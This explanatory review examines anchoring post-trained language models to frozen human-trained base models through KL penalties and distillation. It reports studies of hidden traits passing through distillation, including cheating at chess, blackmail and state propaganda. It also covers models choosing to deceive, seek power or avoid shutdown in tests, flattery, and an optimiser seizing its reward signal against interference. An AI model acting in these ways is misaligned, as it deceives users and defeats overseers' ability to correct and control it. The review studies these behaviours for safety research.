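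Approximate likelihood matching, which *Universal Cross-Tokenizer Distillation via Approximate Likelihood Matching* (2025) introduced, keeps more of the content:

1. The software cuts the same text with both tokenizers.
2. It finds the stretches that begin and end at the same place in both versions. In the earlier example, the shortest such stretch is the whole word "unhelpful".
3. For each model, it multiplies the probabilities of the tokens in a stretch to get the probability of the stretch.
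4. It compares the two results, treating every other possible continuation as a single alternative.

If the old model gives "unhelpful" a probability of 10% and the new one gives it 20%, the KL divergence of the old model from the new one is 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.2) + 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.8), or about 0.04 nats. An optional correction accounts for the fact that a token boundary can reveal what comes next. For instance, the token "Worl" can't be followed by a "d", because the tokenizer would have used "World" instead.

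The method yields one number per stretch, where models with a shared tokenizer could compare a probability for every token in the vocabulary. *Cross-Tokenizer On-Policy Distillation via Byte-Prefix Marginalization* (2026) reviews what this and other methods discard:

| Method | What the software compares | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| Universal logit distillation | Probabilities in order of size | Which token each probability belongs to |
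| GOLD | The same, plus tokens in both vocabularies | The identity of tokens that only one model has |
| SimCT | Short continuations that both tokenizers can express | The rest of the vocabulary, and many positions |
| Dual-space distillation | Outputs, through a learned projection into a shared space | Whatever the projection gets wrong |
| Approximate likelihood matching | The probability of each aligned stretch | How the remaining probability is divided |

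Another approach converts a model's token probabilities into probabilities for the next byte, the small unit of data computers use to store text. Two models converted this way share a vocabulary of 256 possible bytes. *Cross-Tokenizer Likelihood Scoring Algorithms for Language Model Distillation* (2025) converts Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct this way.

It also shows that training a student on a crude comparison with a much better teacher can leave the student slightly worse than before. The student, a small assistant model called Gemma 2 2B, solved 52.3% of a set of school mathematics problems before any further training. The teacher, a specialised mathematics model, solved 88.4%. The student solved only 47.1% after universal logit distillation and 51.5% after dual-space distillation.

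Developers could also convert the anchor to the new tokenizer once, then use it as an ordinary reference. In the experiments with approximate likelihood matching, moving Llama 3.2 3B to another model's tokenizer lowered its average benchmark score only from 59.3 to 58.6, while Gemma 2 2B fell from 58.0 to 55.1. Converting the models to bytes lowered the averages further, to 52.0 for Llama and 50.6 for Gemma. Each conversion changes the anchor a little, so developers should always convert from the original, because converting the latest conversion would create another chained reference.

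### Carrying over a difference instead of a model

The formula for the optimal penalised model suggests a different use for old models. Taking logarithms and rearranging it gives

ln[ π_tuned(y | x) / π_base(y | x) ] = r(x, y)/β − ln Z(x)

For a given prompt, the log-probability difference between a tuned model and its base is therefore the reward that the tuning optimised, divided by β, plus a constant. Developers can compute this difference from a small pair of models and add it to the log-probabilities of a large untuned one:

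ln π_new = ln π_large base + ( ln π_small tuned − ln π_small base ) + constant

The large model then behaves roughly as if it had received the small model's post-training. Emulated fine-tuning and proxy-tuning both use this sum. *Tuning Language Models by Proxy* (2024) presents it as a way to adjust a model's output at each token without changing its weights.

For example, suppose post-training raised a small model's chance of giving a frank reply from 50% to 90%, multiplying the odds by nine. If a large untuned model gives the frank reply 30% of the time, the same adjustment raises that to 79%.

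The small and large models can use different tokenizers if the software combines their predictions at the byte level. *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time* (2025) used tuned and untuned versions of OLMo 2 1B to steer the untuned Llama 3.1 8B, which has a different tokenizer. The combination consistently outperformed both the large base model and the small tuned model.

Developers could therefore keep an old, well-studied base model and the assistant they made from it, and apply the difference between the two to every new base model. This would preserve what the old post-training changed, but everything else would still come from the new base, including any drift from its pretraining data. The method also requires running three models for every token. On text too difficult for the two small models, such as an advanced proof, the difference between them may have little to do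 with quality.

### Keeping the text and retraining the anchor

Developers could keep the human-written text fixed, rather than the old weights, and train a new base model on it whenever they change the architecture. This new anchor would have the current tokenizer, a longer context and a suitable size.

A larger model trained on the same text should also predict that text better, which would make the anchor a closer match to human writing. Regularizing toward the original weights, by contrast, preserves all the mistakes the first network made in modelling it.

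However, retraining does not reproduce the old model exactly, because networks trained on the same corpus vary with their random initial weights and the order of the documents. Developers would have to check how much any difference between the old and new anchors matters. They would also have to pay for a pretraining run each time, and the text would still be old. Adding recent documents would bring in new knowledge, but also model-written text.

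Copying the old model into a new architecture by distillation may take less compute, since distilling a model takes less than pretraining it did, according to Redwood Research's *AI safety techniques leveraging distillation*. But the copy would inherit the old model's errors, and each further copy would add its own.

The version that needs the least compute uses no anchor model. Developers can add the ordinary text-prediction loss on the preserved documents to the new model's training, as OpenAI did for InstructGPT. Any tokenizer can process those documents, and no old network has to run. This keeps the new model able to predict human text, but it can still behave quite differently when it acts as an assistant.

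### Distillation as an alternative to a penalty

Developers who use the old model as a teacher must choose whether the teacher or the student generates the training text. In the older method, which Lambert calls offline distillation, the teacher generates replies and the student learns to predict them. This minimises the forward KL, KL(teacher ‖ student).

With a base model as the teacher, the method is better suited to preserving how a model continues documents than how it answers questions. When Lambert gave Llama 3.1 405B Base the opening "The president of the united states in 2006 was", it continued with George W. Bush and then went on to legislation, international treaties and facts about the calendar. An assistant trained on many such continuations would become less useful.

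Offline distillation also does not train the student to recover from its own mistakes. The student trains only on text the teacher wrote, but in use it must continue its own text. In a classic analysis of imitation learning, the resulting errors can grow with the square of the sequence length, so doubling the length can quadruple them. Lambert treats this analysis as an analogy for language models because its assumptions do not fit them exactly.

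On-policy distillation addresses this by having the student write the text. The teacher then scores every token, and training typically minimises the reverse KL, KL(student ‖ teacher). The learning signal for each token is

ln π_teacher − ln π_student

which is positive when the teacher rates the token as more likely than the student does. Lambert notes that some implementations feed this number directly into reinforcement learning as a reward. As *Learning What to Imitate* (2026) explains, who writes the text and which way the KL runs are separate choices, and either direction works with the student's own text.

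With a frozen base model as the teacher, the usual on-policy method minimises the same quantity as the KL penalty, but without a reward. On its own, it would turn the new model back into the old one. To keep the new abilities, developers would have to add a reward or a second teacher, and would again need a weight like β to balance that addition against the base model.

Lambert lists Alibaba's Qwen3, Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash, Zhipu AI's GLM-5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro among the leading models trained with newer forms of distillation in 2025 and 2026. In one version, several teachers score the student's text, and each teacher's weight depends on the prompt. A teacher may be a specialist in mathematics or code, or an earlier checkpoint from the same training process. Software for using an old model as a teacher therefore already exists. But these earlier checkpoints come from recent stages of training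 and usually share the student's tokenizer, so they are much easier to use than an original base model several generations old.

The teacher's scores may also become less useful as the reply gets longer, a problem that *Your Teacher Can't Help You Here* (2026) calls supervision fidelity decay. A base model is particularly vulnerable to this because it is trained to continue whatever text it receives. If a reply opens with flattery, more flattery becomes a likely continuation. The penalty from the old model then falls mostly on the first few tokens, and the rest of a sycophantic reply may add little to it.

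### When the teacher is weaker than the student

Suppose a new model would answer a type of mathematics question correctly 99% of the time, and the old teacher only 5%. Developers give matching the teacher a weight of 20% and the new model's other training 80%. If both parts use the forward KL, the best compromise is a weighted average of the two distributions, and accuracy falls to 80%. If both use the reverse KL, the best compromise averages their logarithms instead, and accuracy is about 96%. The reverse KL lowers accuracy less because the new model can give most of the teacher's wrong answers little probability without a large penalty.

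A student model can outperform the weaker model that labels its training data. In 2023, Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-4 on labels from a model about as capable as GPT-2. They added a term to the loss that encouraged GPT-4 to trust its own confident answers, and it came close to GPT-3.5's performance on language tasks. GPT-4 recovered much of what it already knew despite the poor labels, but it still performed worse than it could have with correct ones.

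That experiment tested whether a weak teacher can bring out a student's ability on a task. With an anchor, developers may instead want the student to follow the teacher on honesty but depart from it on mathematics. The student's confidence may not show when it should depart, because a drifted model could be as confident in its new values as in its new proofs.

A stronger teacher does not always produce a better student, either. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) predicts a student's loss on real text from the sizes of the student and teacher and the amount of text each trained on. It reports a "capacity gap", in which improving the teacher eventually makes the student worse. This finding concerns students too weak for their teachers, so it offers little reassurance about students stronger than their teachers. But it suggests that developers should test how an anchor affects a new model rather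 than judge the anchor by its benchmark scores.

### Traits that pass through unrelated text

Distillation can also transmit traits that the training text never mentions. In experiments by Vo and colleagues, for example, models passed on a liking for owls through number sequences. Alex Cloud and colleagues first reported this effect in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. It appeared when the teacher and student came from the same base model, but not when, for example, the teacher was GPT-4.1 and the student was a Qwen model. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026) confirms the general result for animal preferences in Qwen2.5-7B, though the size of the effect differed somewhat.

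A short calculation shows why a shared starting point matters. Let both models start from the same weights, and let Δ be the small change that gave the teacher its trait. On any set of prompts, the teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about JΔ, where the matrix J describes how those outputs respond to each weight. A small training step that reduces the squared difference moves the student's weights by ε·JᵀJΔ, where ε is the step size. The overlap between this movement and the teacher's original change is

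Δ · (ε·JᵀJΔ) = ε·‖JΔ‖²

which is never negative. Whatever the prompts are about, imitating the teacher tends to move the student toward the teacher's weights, and the trait can come along. If the student has a different architecture, Δ has no counterpart among its weights and the argument no longer applies.

A teacher can pass on much more than a liking for owls in this way. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) experimented with teachers and students from the same base model. They trained a teacher to answer in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name. A student trained only on the teacher's number sequences answered in French for 23.5% of prompts with women's names and none with men's names. In another test, they steered a teacher to cheat at a computer chess game. Students trained on its numbers tried to cheat in 58% of games, compared with 11% for the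 original model.

Training a student to match a teacher's probabilities sometimes transmitted more than training it on the teacher's text. Dubiński and colleagues trained a teacher model to predict the outputs of a small random neural network, which no student could have learned in pretraining. The teacher's predictions explained 92% of the variation in the network's outputs. When a student was trained to match the probabilities of the teacher's 32 most likely next words on unrelated text, its predictions explained 38%. The predictions of a student trained on the words the teacher produced explained none.

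Some researchers have doubted how robust the effect is. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that it disappeared when they trained all of a model's weights instead of using LoRA, which saves compute by training only a small set of added parameters. Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, traced this largely to the amount of data. After training on 25,800 number sequences from a teacher model with a preference for cats, a student with all its weights trained named the cat as its favourite animal 3% of the time, compared with 87% for a student using the smallest LoRA setting. With 500,000 sequences, training all the weights also transmitted the preference strongly.

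Feng and colleagues also tested the kind of penalty the proposal relies on. From an existing preference dataset, they picked examples that matched the preferences of a model told to love owls unusually well, then trained an ordinary 1-billion-parameter model on them with DPO. Raising the penalty's strength, β, from 0.04 to 0.16 kept the student closer to its reference, which had no special preference for owls, but it also strengthened the student's preference for owls, regardless of how many parameters they trained. At β = 0.02, the student barely acquired the preference.

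Their explanation is that regularization favours simple changes. Liking owls is one small change that helps fit every example, whereas memorising each example would take the student further from its reference. The effect must reverse at some point, because a large enough β would stop the student from changing. The experiment covered one harmless preference in a small model, but it is direct evidence that moderately strengthening the tie to a clean reference can make a hidden trait spread more.

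Later work also found some transfer between models with different starting points. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, trained many pairs of small base models on number sequences. When teacher and student came from the same Pythia model, 97% of students ended with a stronger preference than any control student, and the median increase among them was 35 percentage points. When both the initial weights and the order of the training data differed, 19% did, with a median increase of 0.8 points. Between Pythia and OLMo models, which have different architectures, the figures were 14% and 2.5 points. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) attributes much of the effect to features specific to one model, which would explain why it weakens between models.

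On-policy distillation crossed these boundaries more easily. Tang and colleagues had students write ordinary text, removed anything that mentioned the chosen animal, and trained the students to match a teacher's probabilities. A preference for bears passed from teacher to student in 26 of 30 pairings of different models. A teacher with 160 million parameters passed it to every larger Pythia model up to 2.8 billion, so a small old model can influence a bigger student. But much of this influence was fairly direct, because the teacher gave slightly more probability to animal words throughout the text, even though none appeared. In a related test, when they left animal names out of the comparison, almost nothing passed from the 160-million-parameter model to one with 410 million.

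Traits can also spread between model families through ordinary replies. In *Open distillation of hereditary traits*, Arthur Conmy trained a Llama base model on answers by a Qwen model that often repeats Chinese state positions. Conmy removed the few answers that touched on China, but the student still denied about 35% of documented facts on sensitive Chinese topics, versus about 1% for the untrained model. Adding 660 answers about China from a more honest model lowered that rate to about 5%. Other traits spread less reliably. A tendency to blackmail in a staged scenario spread from one Gemma model to a Nemotron model, whose rate rose from 5% to 26%, but hardly spread to a smaller Qwen base model.

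Changing the architecture therefore weakens an original anchor's influence beyond the prompts used in training. If a new model starts from the anchor's own weights, training it to match the anchor on some prompts should also move its behaviour on others partway back toward the anchor's, by the same calculation that explains the owl result. If it starts from different weights, this effect is much weaker, and developers would need to include the old model's scores or replies for every kind of situation where they want it to influence the new one.

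Sharing the original weights has a drawback too, because a model that starts from the same base as its predecessor can pick up hidden traits from any data the predecessor generated. The results of Feng and colleagues suggest that a KL penalty may not prevent this. Retraining from the preserved human text with new initial weights would reduce this transfer, although Conmy's experiments suggest that some traits would still get through.

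## What does a human-trained base model contain that is worth preserving?

An old model can score a new model's replies, with some loss, but the scores are useful only if the old model contains something worth keeping. A base model might preserve three things: language and concepts that people can understand, the range of ways in which people behave, and good values. The first two follow fairly directly from its training, because a model can't predict human text well without them. Good values don't follow in the same way, because the model has to predict cruel and deceptive writers as well as kind ones.

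### Language and concepts that people can follow

People direct language models with words, so the words need to keep their ordinary meanings. Pope argues that a model trained only on a fixed body of human writing has to learn relations between words that people understand. Later training may weaken these relations. In Pope's example, reinforcement learning on mathematics problems makes a model's final answers more accurate but its written reasoning less so. If this continued over many generations, people would find it harder to give feedback on a model's behaviour or to see the basis for its decisions.

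Base models also learn moral concepts. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (Yu, Yi and colleagues, 2026) studied the internal activity of 14 base and instruction-tuned models. It used a psychological theory that divides moral concerns into care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity, and found a separate direction in the models' activity for each. When tested on Reddit posts that people had labelled, the models' distinctions broadly matched the human ones. These distinctions arose in pretraining, and post-training changed them selectively. However, a model can represent loyalty without being loyal, so these results don't show that the models hold moral values.

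A single round of post-training seems to leave most concepts in place. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) reports that tools trained to pick out concepts inside a base model usually also work on the assistant made from it. It cautions that concepts carried over from pretraining may be easier to find than new ones. The evidence also covers only one step from base model to assistant, so it can't show which concepts would last over many generations.

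### The range of human behaviour

Base models predict human behavior better than the assistants made from them do. For *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) assembled transcripts of hundreds of psychology experiments, with about 208,000 participants and 26 million responses. They measured how much probability Qwen, Llama and Olmo models assigned to each participant's actual responses. The base model predicted the responses better than its post-trained version in almost every comparison.

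The average difference was small, at 0.11 standard deviations for instruction-tuned models and 0.14 for reasoning models, but it has been growing. Among instruction-tuned Qwen models, it rose from 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.16 in Qwen3.5, even though the base models became better at predicting people. A developer who used each new assistant as the next reference could therefore move further from human behaviour each time.

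The difference is larger where people depart from textbook advice. *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) compared how well 120 pairs of base and post-trained models predicted 10,050 human decisions in bargaining, persuasion and similar multi-round games. People bluff and retaliate in such games, and the base model predicted their decisions better in 213 of 235 comparisons. The post-trained models did better on one-shot games, by about four to one, and on choices between lotteries, by about two to one. *SimBench* (2025) reports a similar split for survey-style questions, with base models more accurate where people disagree and instruction-tuned models more accurate where they agree.

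Post-training seems to move a model from imitating what people do toward doing what people approve of, which is largely its purpose. Developers may want an assistant that can predict retaliation but does not retaliate. They would want to preserve the model's ability to represent many kinds of people, but that ability can fade along with the tendency to act like them.

In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) trained three models toward one side of a cultural disagreement, such as individualism over collectivism. The models soon gave the favoured answer almost every time. They also became worse at giving the other answer when a prompt explicitly asked for it, mainly because they could no longer identify which answer expressed that view. Outright refusal explained only a small share of the failures.

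Weakening the regularization toward the base model made both problems worse, in RLHF and in DPO. This is fairly direct evidence that regularizing toward a base model preserves range. Extra training on recognising the two views also restored much of the lost ability, so regularization isn't the only way to preserve range. The researchers also trained toward one side only, which real post-training rarely does. But ordinary preference data may narrow models too. *Are Human-Aligned Models Models of Humans?* (2026) finds that optimising for human preferences covers less of human behaviour than weighting the same human-written responses equally.

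A base model's range is still limited to people whose writing is in its training data. Yu and colleagues note that English-heavy data can skew models toward Western values. A base model is also not the best possible model of people. Binz and colleagues found that Centaur, a model fine-tuned on earlier psychology experiments, predicted behaviour in new experiments better than its base model did, by 0.28 standard deviations.

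### Good values

Marks and colleagues illustrate what predicting people involves with a story they gave to the base model of Claude Sonnet 4.5. In the opening, Linda asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a job, unaware that he wants it himself. The model continued with David writing a lukewarm reference that left her little chance of getting the job. Writing this believable continuation requires a model of how people deceive one another.

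On one account, a model learns to simulate many characters in pretraining, and post-training selects and refines one of them, the assistant. Its proponents are unsure how complete it is. It would explain emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow flawed task, such as writing insecure code, leads to broadly harmful behaviour. Research on GPT-4o found that an internal feature controlling this behaviour is also active on quotations from morally questionable characters in pretraining text. If the account is right, a frozen base model preserves those characters too, and staying close to it does not by itself guarantee good behaviour.

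Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, measured how base models behave when they play an AI assistant. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, varying only what the training text contained about AI. Each model then chose between two actions in situations that gave an AI a reason to deceive people, gain power or avoid being shut down. The table shows how often each model chose the harmful action, with separate figures for questions based on articles and on textbooks.

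| Training text | Article questions | Textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Stories and reports of misaligned AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Stories and reports of well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

Choosing at random would give 50%, so the ordinary base model only slightly preferred the better action. The benefit of the good examples survived post-training. After identical fine-tuning, and with an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, the ordinary model chose the harmful action 34% of the time on the article questions, compared with 9% for the model trained on good examples. The effect of the bad examples did not last, because after the same fine-tuning the model trained on them chose the harmful action less often than the ordinary model.

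Other language models wrote the added documents, which made up about 1% of the training text. The best-behaved base model in this experiment was therefore trained on more AI-written text than the ordinary one, so a developer choosing an anchor may have to trade human authorship against good conduct. The experiment tested small models on multiple-choice questions, though, and larger models in realistic tasks may behave differently.

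Base models also have political leanings. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025) finds a strong correlation (r = 0.88) between the stances in training data and those that models express on eight policy issues. The skew in the data matched the stances of assistants and also those of most base models.

### Which stage sets an assistant's values

If post-training selects the assistant's character, the choice of anchor depends on when during post-training this happens. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) followed Llama 3 and Qwen3 models through post-training, repeatedly asking them 550 questions on topics such as immigration and abortion. GPT-4o classified each reply as supportive, neutral or opposed.

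Most of the change in the models' values came early, when the models learned from example replies. One Llama model trained on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with GPT-3.5, became 38 percentage points more likely to take a neutral position on immigration, and most of this shift happened in the first tenth of that training. The same model trained on Alpaca, a set of machine-written instructions and replies, became more supportive of immigration. Developers mostly use these datasets to teach models to follow instructions, so the changes in values were unintended.

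Later training on human preferences usually changed these positions much less. One reason was that the preferred and rejected replies in common datasets express similar values and differ mainly in style. Bhatia and colleagues therefore built a dataset in which the two replies took opposite sides. When the preferred replies supported immigration, DPO raised one model's support for it by 53 points, while reinforcement learning with a KL penalty barely changed it. They attribute the small change to the penalty, which kept the model close to its state after fine-tuning on examples. Lowering the penalty's weight, β, produced larger shifts.

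Something similar holds for at least one family of leading models. In *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* (2026), Google DeepMind's interpretability team applied only the fine-tuning on examples to the base models of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash. The resulting models behaved much like the finished products in tests of moral dilemmas, unsafe replies and cheating on a programming task. The team had not expected this and does not claim that it applies to other companies' models.

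### Raw base model or early assistant?

These findings support using an early assistant, trained on human examples and feedback, as the reference model for values. Suppose a base model replies to a weak poem frankly half the time and with flattery the other half, while an early assistant is frank 95% of the time. A later reward mistakenly scores flattery one point higher than frankness, and β is 0.5. Training to the optimum multiplies the odds of flattery by 7.4 with either reference. A model regularized toward the base model then flatters 88% of the time, and one regularized toward the early assistant does so 28% of the time.

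Li and colleagues ask that an anchor be a standard somebody has authorised. An early assistant also comes closer to this than a base model does, because its developers chose the behaviour they trained. It need not lose much of the human range either, since the difference of only 0.02 standard deviations in Qwen2 suggests that some earlier assistants kept close to the range of their base models.

One argument for using the raw base model is that an early assistant preserves its developers' mistakes along with their intentions. A model fine-tuned on WildChat would carry GPT-3.5's tendency toward neutrality into every later generation, although nobody decided that it should. A base model depends less on one company's datasets and a small group of raters, and it keeps minority views that post-training suppresses. It is probably the better reference for preserving language and range, but an early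 assistant is better for preserving conduct, provided that developers have examined it closely first.

Developers could also keep the raw weights and choose the character with a prompt. Marks and colleagues recall that, before assistants had much post-training, researchers showed a base model fourteen sample conversations with a helpful assistant and let it continue the pattern. Developers could put similar conversations before each reply the frozen model scores. If each conversation were independent evidence and twice as likely to come from a frank writer as from a flatterer, fourteen would multiply the odds of a frank writer by about 16,000. Real models won't update this neatly, and the prompt would take up space in an old model's short context. But developers could read and correct fourteen conversations far more easily than a set of weights.

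### The pull back toward pretraining

Some evidence suggests that pretraining already acts as a kind of anchor. *Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji, Wang et al., 2024) argues that models resist post-training and tend to return to their pretraining distribution when developers train them further, which the paper calls elasticity.

The theory treats a model as a program for compressing text, since text that a model predicts well takes fewer bits to store. When further training disturbs the model, its compression of each earlier dataset worsens in inverse proportion to that dataset's size. If the pretraining text is 10,000 times as large as the post-training data, the model's fit to the post-training data should worsen roughly 10,000 times as fast as its fit to the pretraining text.

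In one experiment, researchers saved three versions of each model during fine-tuning. They then trained earlier versions on the outputs of later ones, and later versions on the outputs of earlier ones. Training later versions on earlier outputs gave a lower training loss in all 27 comparisons, although some differences were tiny. In another experiment, they trained two models on between 1,000 and 10,000 safe replies and then on up to 2,000 unsafe ones. The models that had seen more safe replies started with better scores, but their scores fell faster at first and then more slowly. This pattern was stronger in larger models and in models with more pretraining.

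The second experiment deliberately pushed the models toward unsafe replies, so it shows how easily further training can undo post-training, not that models drift back on their own. Ji and colleagues also acknowledge that their proof assumes a particular statistical distribution of text and that they did not follow models through all of pretraining and alignment.

*Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) trained Gemma 2 2B toward a behaviour, then reversed the training until the behaviour returned to its original level. The model still gave the first round's training data a higher probability than the base model did, which a pull toward pretraining alone does not explain. A model that behaves like its base again may therefore still be affected by the training in between. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) reports that the training examples that conflict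 most with the aligned model's predictions trigger the strongest reversion.

In a line of models, any such pull draws each generation back toward its own pretraining text rather than the frozen original. It would help preserve human language only while that text remained mostly human. It would also work against anchoring to an early assistant, because the model tends to lose its assistant training.

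### Does a human-trained base model still exist?

AI-written text has been entering pretraining data for years. In 2023, Pope thought GPT-4's training data probably already contained text by GPT-3. According to the supplement to *DeepSeek-R1*, DeepSeek trained R1's base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, on 14.8 trillion tokens taken only from ordinary web pages and e-books, without deliberately adding synthetic data. The company still found that some of the web pages contained many answers generated by OpenAI's models, and said its base model may have learned from those models indirectly.

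A small amount of AI text could matter more than its share suggests, because it is concentrated in the kind of text developers would use the anchor to score. Suppose AI wrote 1% of all pages but half of the pages formatted as a question to an assistant followed by an answer. When the anchor scores a chatbot's reply, it relies mostly on what it learned from pages in that format, so its predictions could be about half AI-derived. Regularizing toward the anchor would then partly hold new models to the habits of old chatbots.

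Older models were trained on data with little machine-generated text. The Pythia models, for instance, learned from the Pile, a text collection released at the end of 2020, almost two years before ChatGPT. Even the Pile includes some machine-generated text, such as automatically produced mathematics problems. The Pythia models are also small by current standards, with at most 12 billion parameters. Developers who want a more capable model to regularize toward could train a new one on archived web pages from the same period.

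An older base model trained on less AI text may still be a worse model of people. Binz and colleagues found that newer Qwen base models predicted human behaviour better than older ones, even though the amount of AI text on the web had grown. Better training seems to have outweighed any harm from contamination, at least in psychology experiments. Developers would do better to test how well a candidate anchor predicts people than to judge it by the date of its data alone.

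### An anchor that goes out of date

A frozen model has no information about anything that happened after its training text was collected. Suppose a country elects a new president, and the old model gives the correct name a probability of 1 in 100,000. A new model that gives this name 99% of the time has a KL divergence of about 11.3 nats from the old model on that question. At β = 0.1, this is optimal only if the reward for the correct name is 1.6 points higher than for the alternatives. A new model that gave the previous president's name would have almost no divergence.

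Developers could reduce this problem by putting a recent news article in the prompt, which would make the old model more likely to predict the new name. Models already make date errors without an anchor to an old model. Google DeepMind lists "date confusion" among the "hereditary traits" that Gemini has after fine-tuning on examples, and tests for it with 800 prompts that ask for summaries of documents dated 2026.

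Moral views go out of date too. A base model trained on English text from 1850 would give little probability to the statement that women should vote, and regularizing a new model toward it would penalize the new model for saying so. The penalty may be smaller than for unforeseen events, because a new moral consensus often begins as a minority view already in the text. If 5% of the old model's replies express such a view and 95% of the new model's do, the divergence is about 2.65 nats. But no news article can settle a moral question the way it can settle who won an election, and KL divergence does not show whether a changed view is moral progress or drift.

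An early assistant has the same problem, and it also reflects its raters' judgements at only one moment. Developers could retrain either kind of anchor on recent writing, but if AI systems helped choose or write it, the anchor itself could drift.

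## Does staying close to a human-like model rule out harmful behaviour?

If a frozen base model almost never produces some harmful output, a KL penalty toward that model gives a guarantee that holds regardless of mistakes in the reward.

### A limit on every output

In the formula for the optimal penalised model, the multiplier exp(r/β) can't exceed exp(r_max/β). The divisor Z is the average of that multiplier over the reference model's replies, so it can't fall below exp(r_min/β). Therefore

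π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ≤ exp( (r_max − r_min)/β ) = exp(R/β)

where R is the gap between the highest and lowest possible reward. With R = 1 and β = 0.5, the limit is about 7.4. If the base model threatens the user in one reply in a million, the optimal model does so in at most 7.4 in a million, even if the reward favours threats. The same factor limits the total probability of any group of replies, and so the average amount of harm.

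The protection weakens quickly as β falls. At β = 0.1 the factor is about 22,000, and at 0.001, the coefficient DeepSeek used for R1-Zero, it has 435 digits. Since no probability can exceed one, a factor that large rules out only replies that the base model gives essentially no probability.

Coefficients from different projects are hard to compare because implementations scale the terms differently. If the software averages the penalty over the 1,000 tokens of a reply instead of summing it, a coefficient of 0.5 is equivalent to a coefficient of 0.0005 on the summed penalty. Rescaling the rewards changes R in the same way. For agents that act step by step, *Behavior-Consistent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes an optimal policy of the same form, which reweights the reference policy's action probabilities in each state. R is then the range of the total reward. An agent that can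 earn one point on each of 100 tasks has R = 100, and at β = 0.5 the factor is exp(200).

The limit also holds only at the optimum, which training may not reach. A KL budget alone guarantees much less. With a budget of 1 nat, a model could raise a one-in-a-million behaviour to about 9.5% of replies if it left the relative odds of all other replies unchanged.

### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor proposed the quantilizer, a system built around a limit of this kind, as a safer alternative to an agent that always picks the highest-scoring action. *New paper* (2015), a summary from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where she worked, describes how it works. Designers start with a probability distribution over actions, such as how likely a person would be to take each one. The quantilizer ranks the actions by expected utility and picks at random from the top fraction q, in proportion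 to their original probabilities.

A quantilizer that picks from the top fraction q of actions makes no action more than 1/q times as likely as it was under the starting distribution, so the expected harm rises by at most the same factor. Picking from the top 10% causes at most ten times as much harm on average as imitating people, and picking from the top 1% causes at most a hundred times as much. A KL penalty with R = 1 and β = 0.5 gives the same limit as picking from the top 13.5%.

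Unlike a KL penalty, a quantilizer uses only the ranking of actions by score. If a faulty score puts a harmful action at the top, the quantilizer is equally likely to choose it whether it leads by one point or by a million.

Carey (2019) sets out the guarantee's conditions in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* It works when the score leaves out harms, but it can fail when the score also leaves out large benefits. People's behaviour may be acceptable on average only because hidden benefits balance hidden harms, and a quantilizer could keep the harmful actions while dropping the beneficial ones.

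Carey also tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks with flawed scores. In a pinball game, for example, a player could score indefinitely by trapping the ball between two bumpers. Ordinary reinforcement learning exploited the flaw in every task, and the quantilizers did better than it on the intended goal. But they clearly beat plain imitation only in a task with a hopping robot, when q was 0.01. In the other two tasks, they did somewhat worse than imitation.

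Repeated choices weaken the guarantee. If an agent makes ten separate choices, each from the top 10%, a particular sequence of actions can become 10 billion times as likely as under the human-like model. Choosing once from the top 10% of whole plans would keep the factor at ten, but the agent would have to choose the entire plan in advance.

Developers still have to decide how large a factor to allow. *Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang et al., 2026) presents a way to choose this limit from data. The user sets a tolerable rate of violations, such as unusable molecule designs. The method takes records of a safe policy's actions, weights each by how much more often the new policy would take that action, and loosens the limit until the estimated risk becomes too high. During use, the system rejects some of the new policy's proposals to stay within the limit. In experiments on designing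 biological sequences, moderate limits even improved the results, because the system wasted fewer trials on designs that could not work.

This method sets the limit in a more principled way than guessing β, but it suits frequent, measurable failures better than rare disasters. It needs a reference policy that is already safe. It also allows conservatively for unseen cases, so certifying a risk of one in a million would take roughly a million recorded cases or more.

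### When the anchor only predicts people

All these limits multiply the probability that the reference model gives to a harmful action. The people behind the training data may never take that action, but a model that predicts them is uncertain about this, so it gives the action some probability. Cohen and colleagues worked out how much a capable optimiser could gain from this uncertainty. Their proof with three policies also showed that closeness to an imitator does not imply closeness to the person it imitates.

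In their theory, trusted people take the first actions in one long history of actions and observations. These people only need to be trustworthy in avoiding the bad outcomes at issue. An ideal Bayesian imitator then predicts what they would do next, using Solomonoff induction. It gives every computer program that could be producing their actions a starting weight, which halves with each extra bit of length, and shifts weight toward the programs that predict best. Finally, an optimiser takes over and maximises a utility function, subject to a cap on its total KL divergence from the imitator over the rest of its life.

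Cohen and colleagues assume that the utility function is imperfect and that nearly maximal scores are dangerous. For example, if operators reward an agent, the surest way for it to keep its reward at the maximum may be to take control of the reward signal and stop anyone from interfering.

Their main theorem concerns an event E that has never happened before. Once E occurs, for any score below the best achievable one, some policy beats that score while its total KL divergence from the imitator stays below a fixed limit. The proof puts this limit at about

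ln 2 · [ K(U) + K(E) + K(s) + d ]

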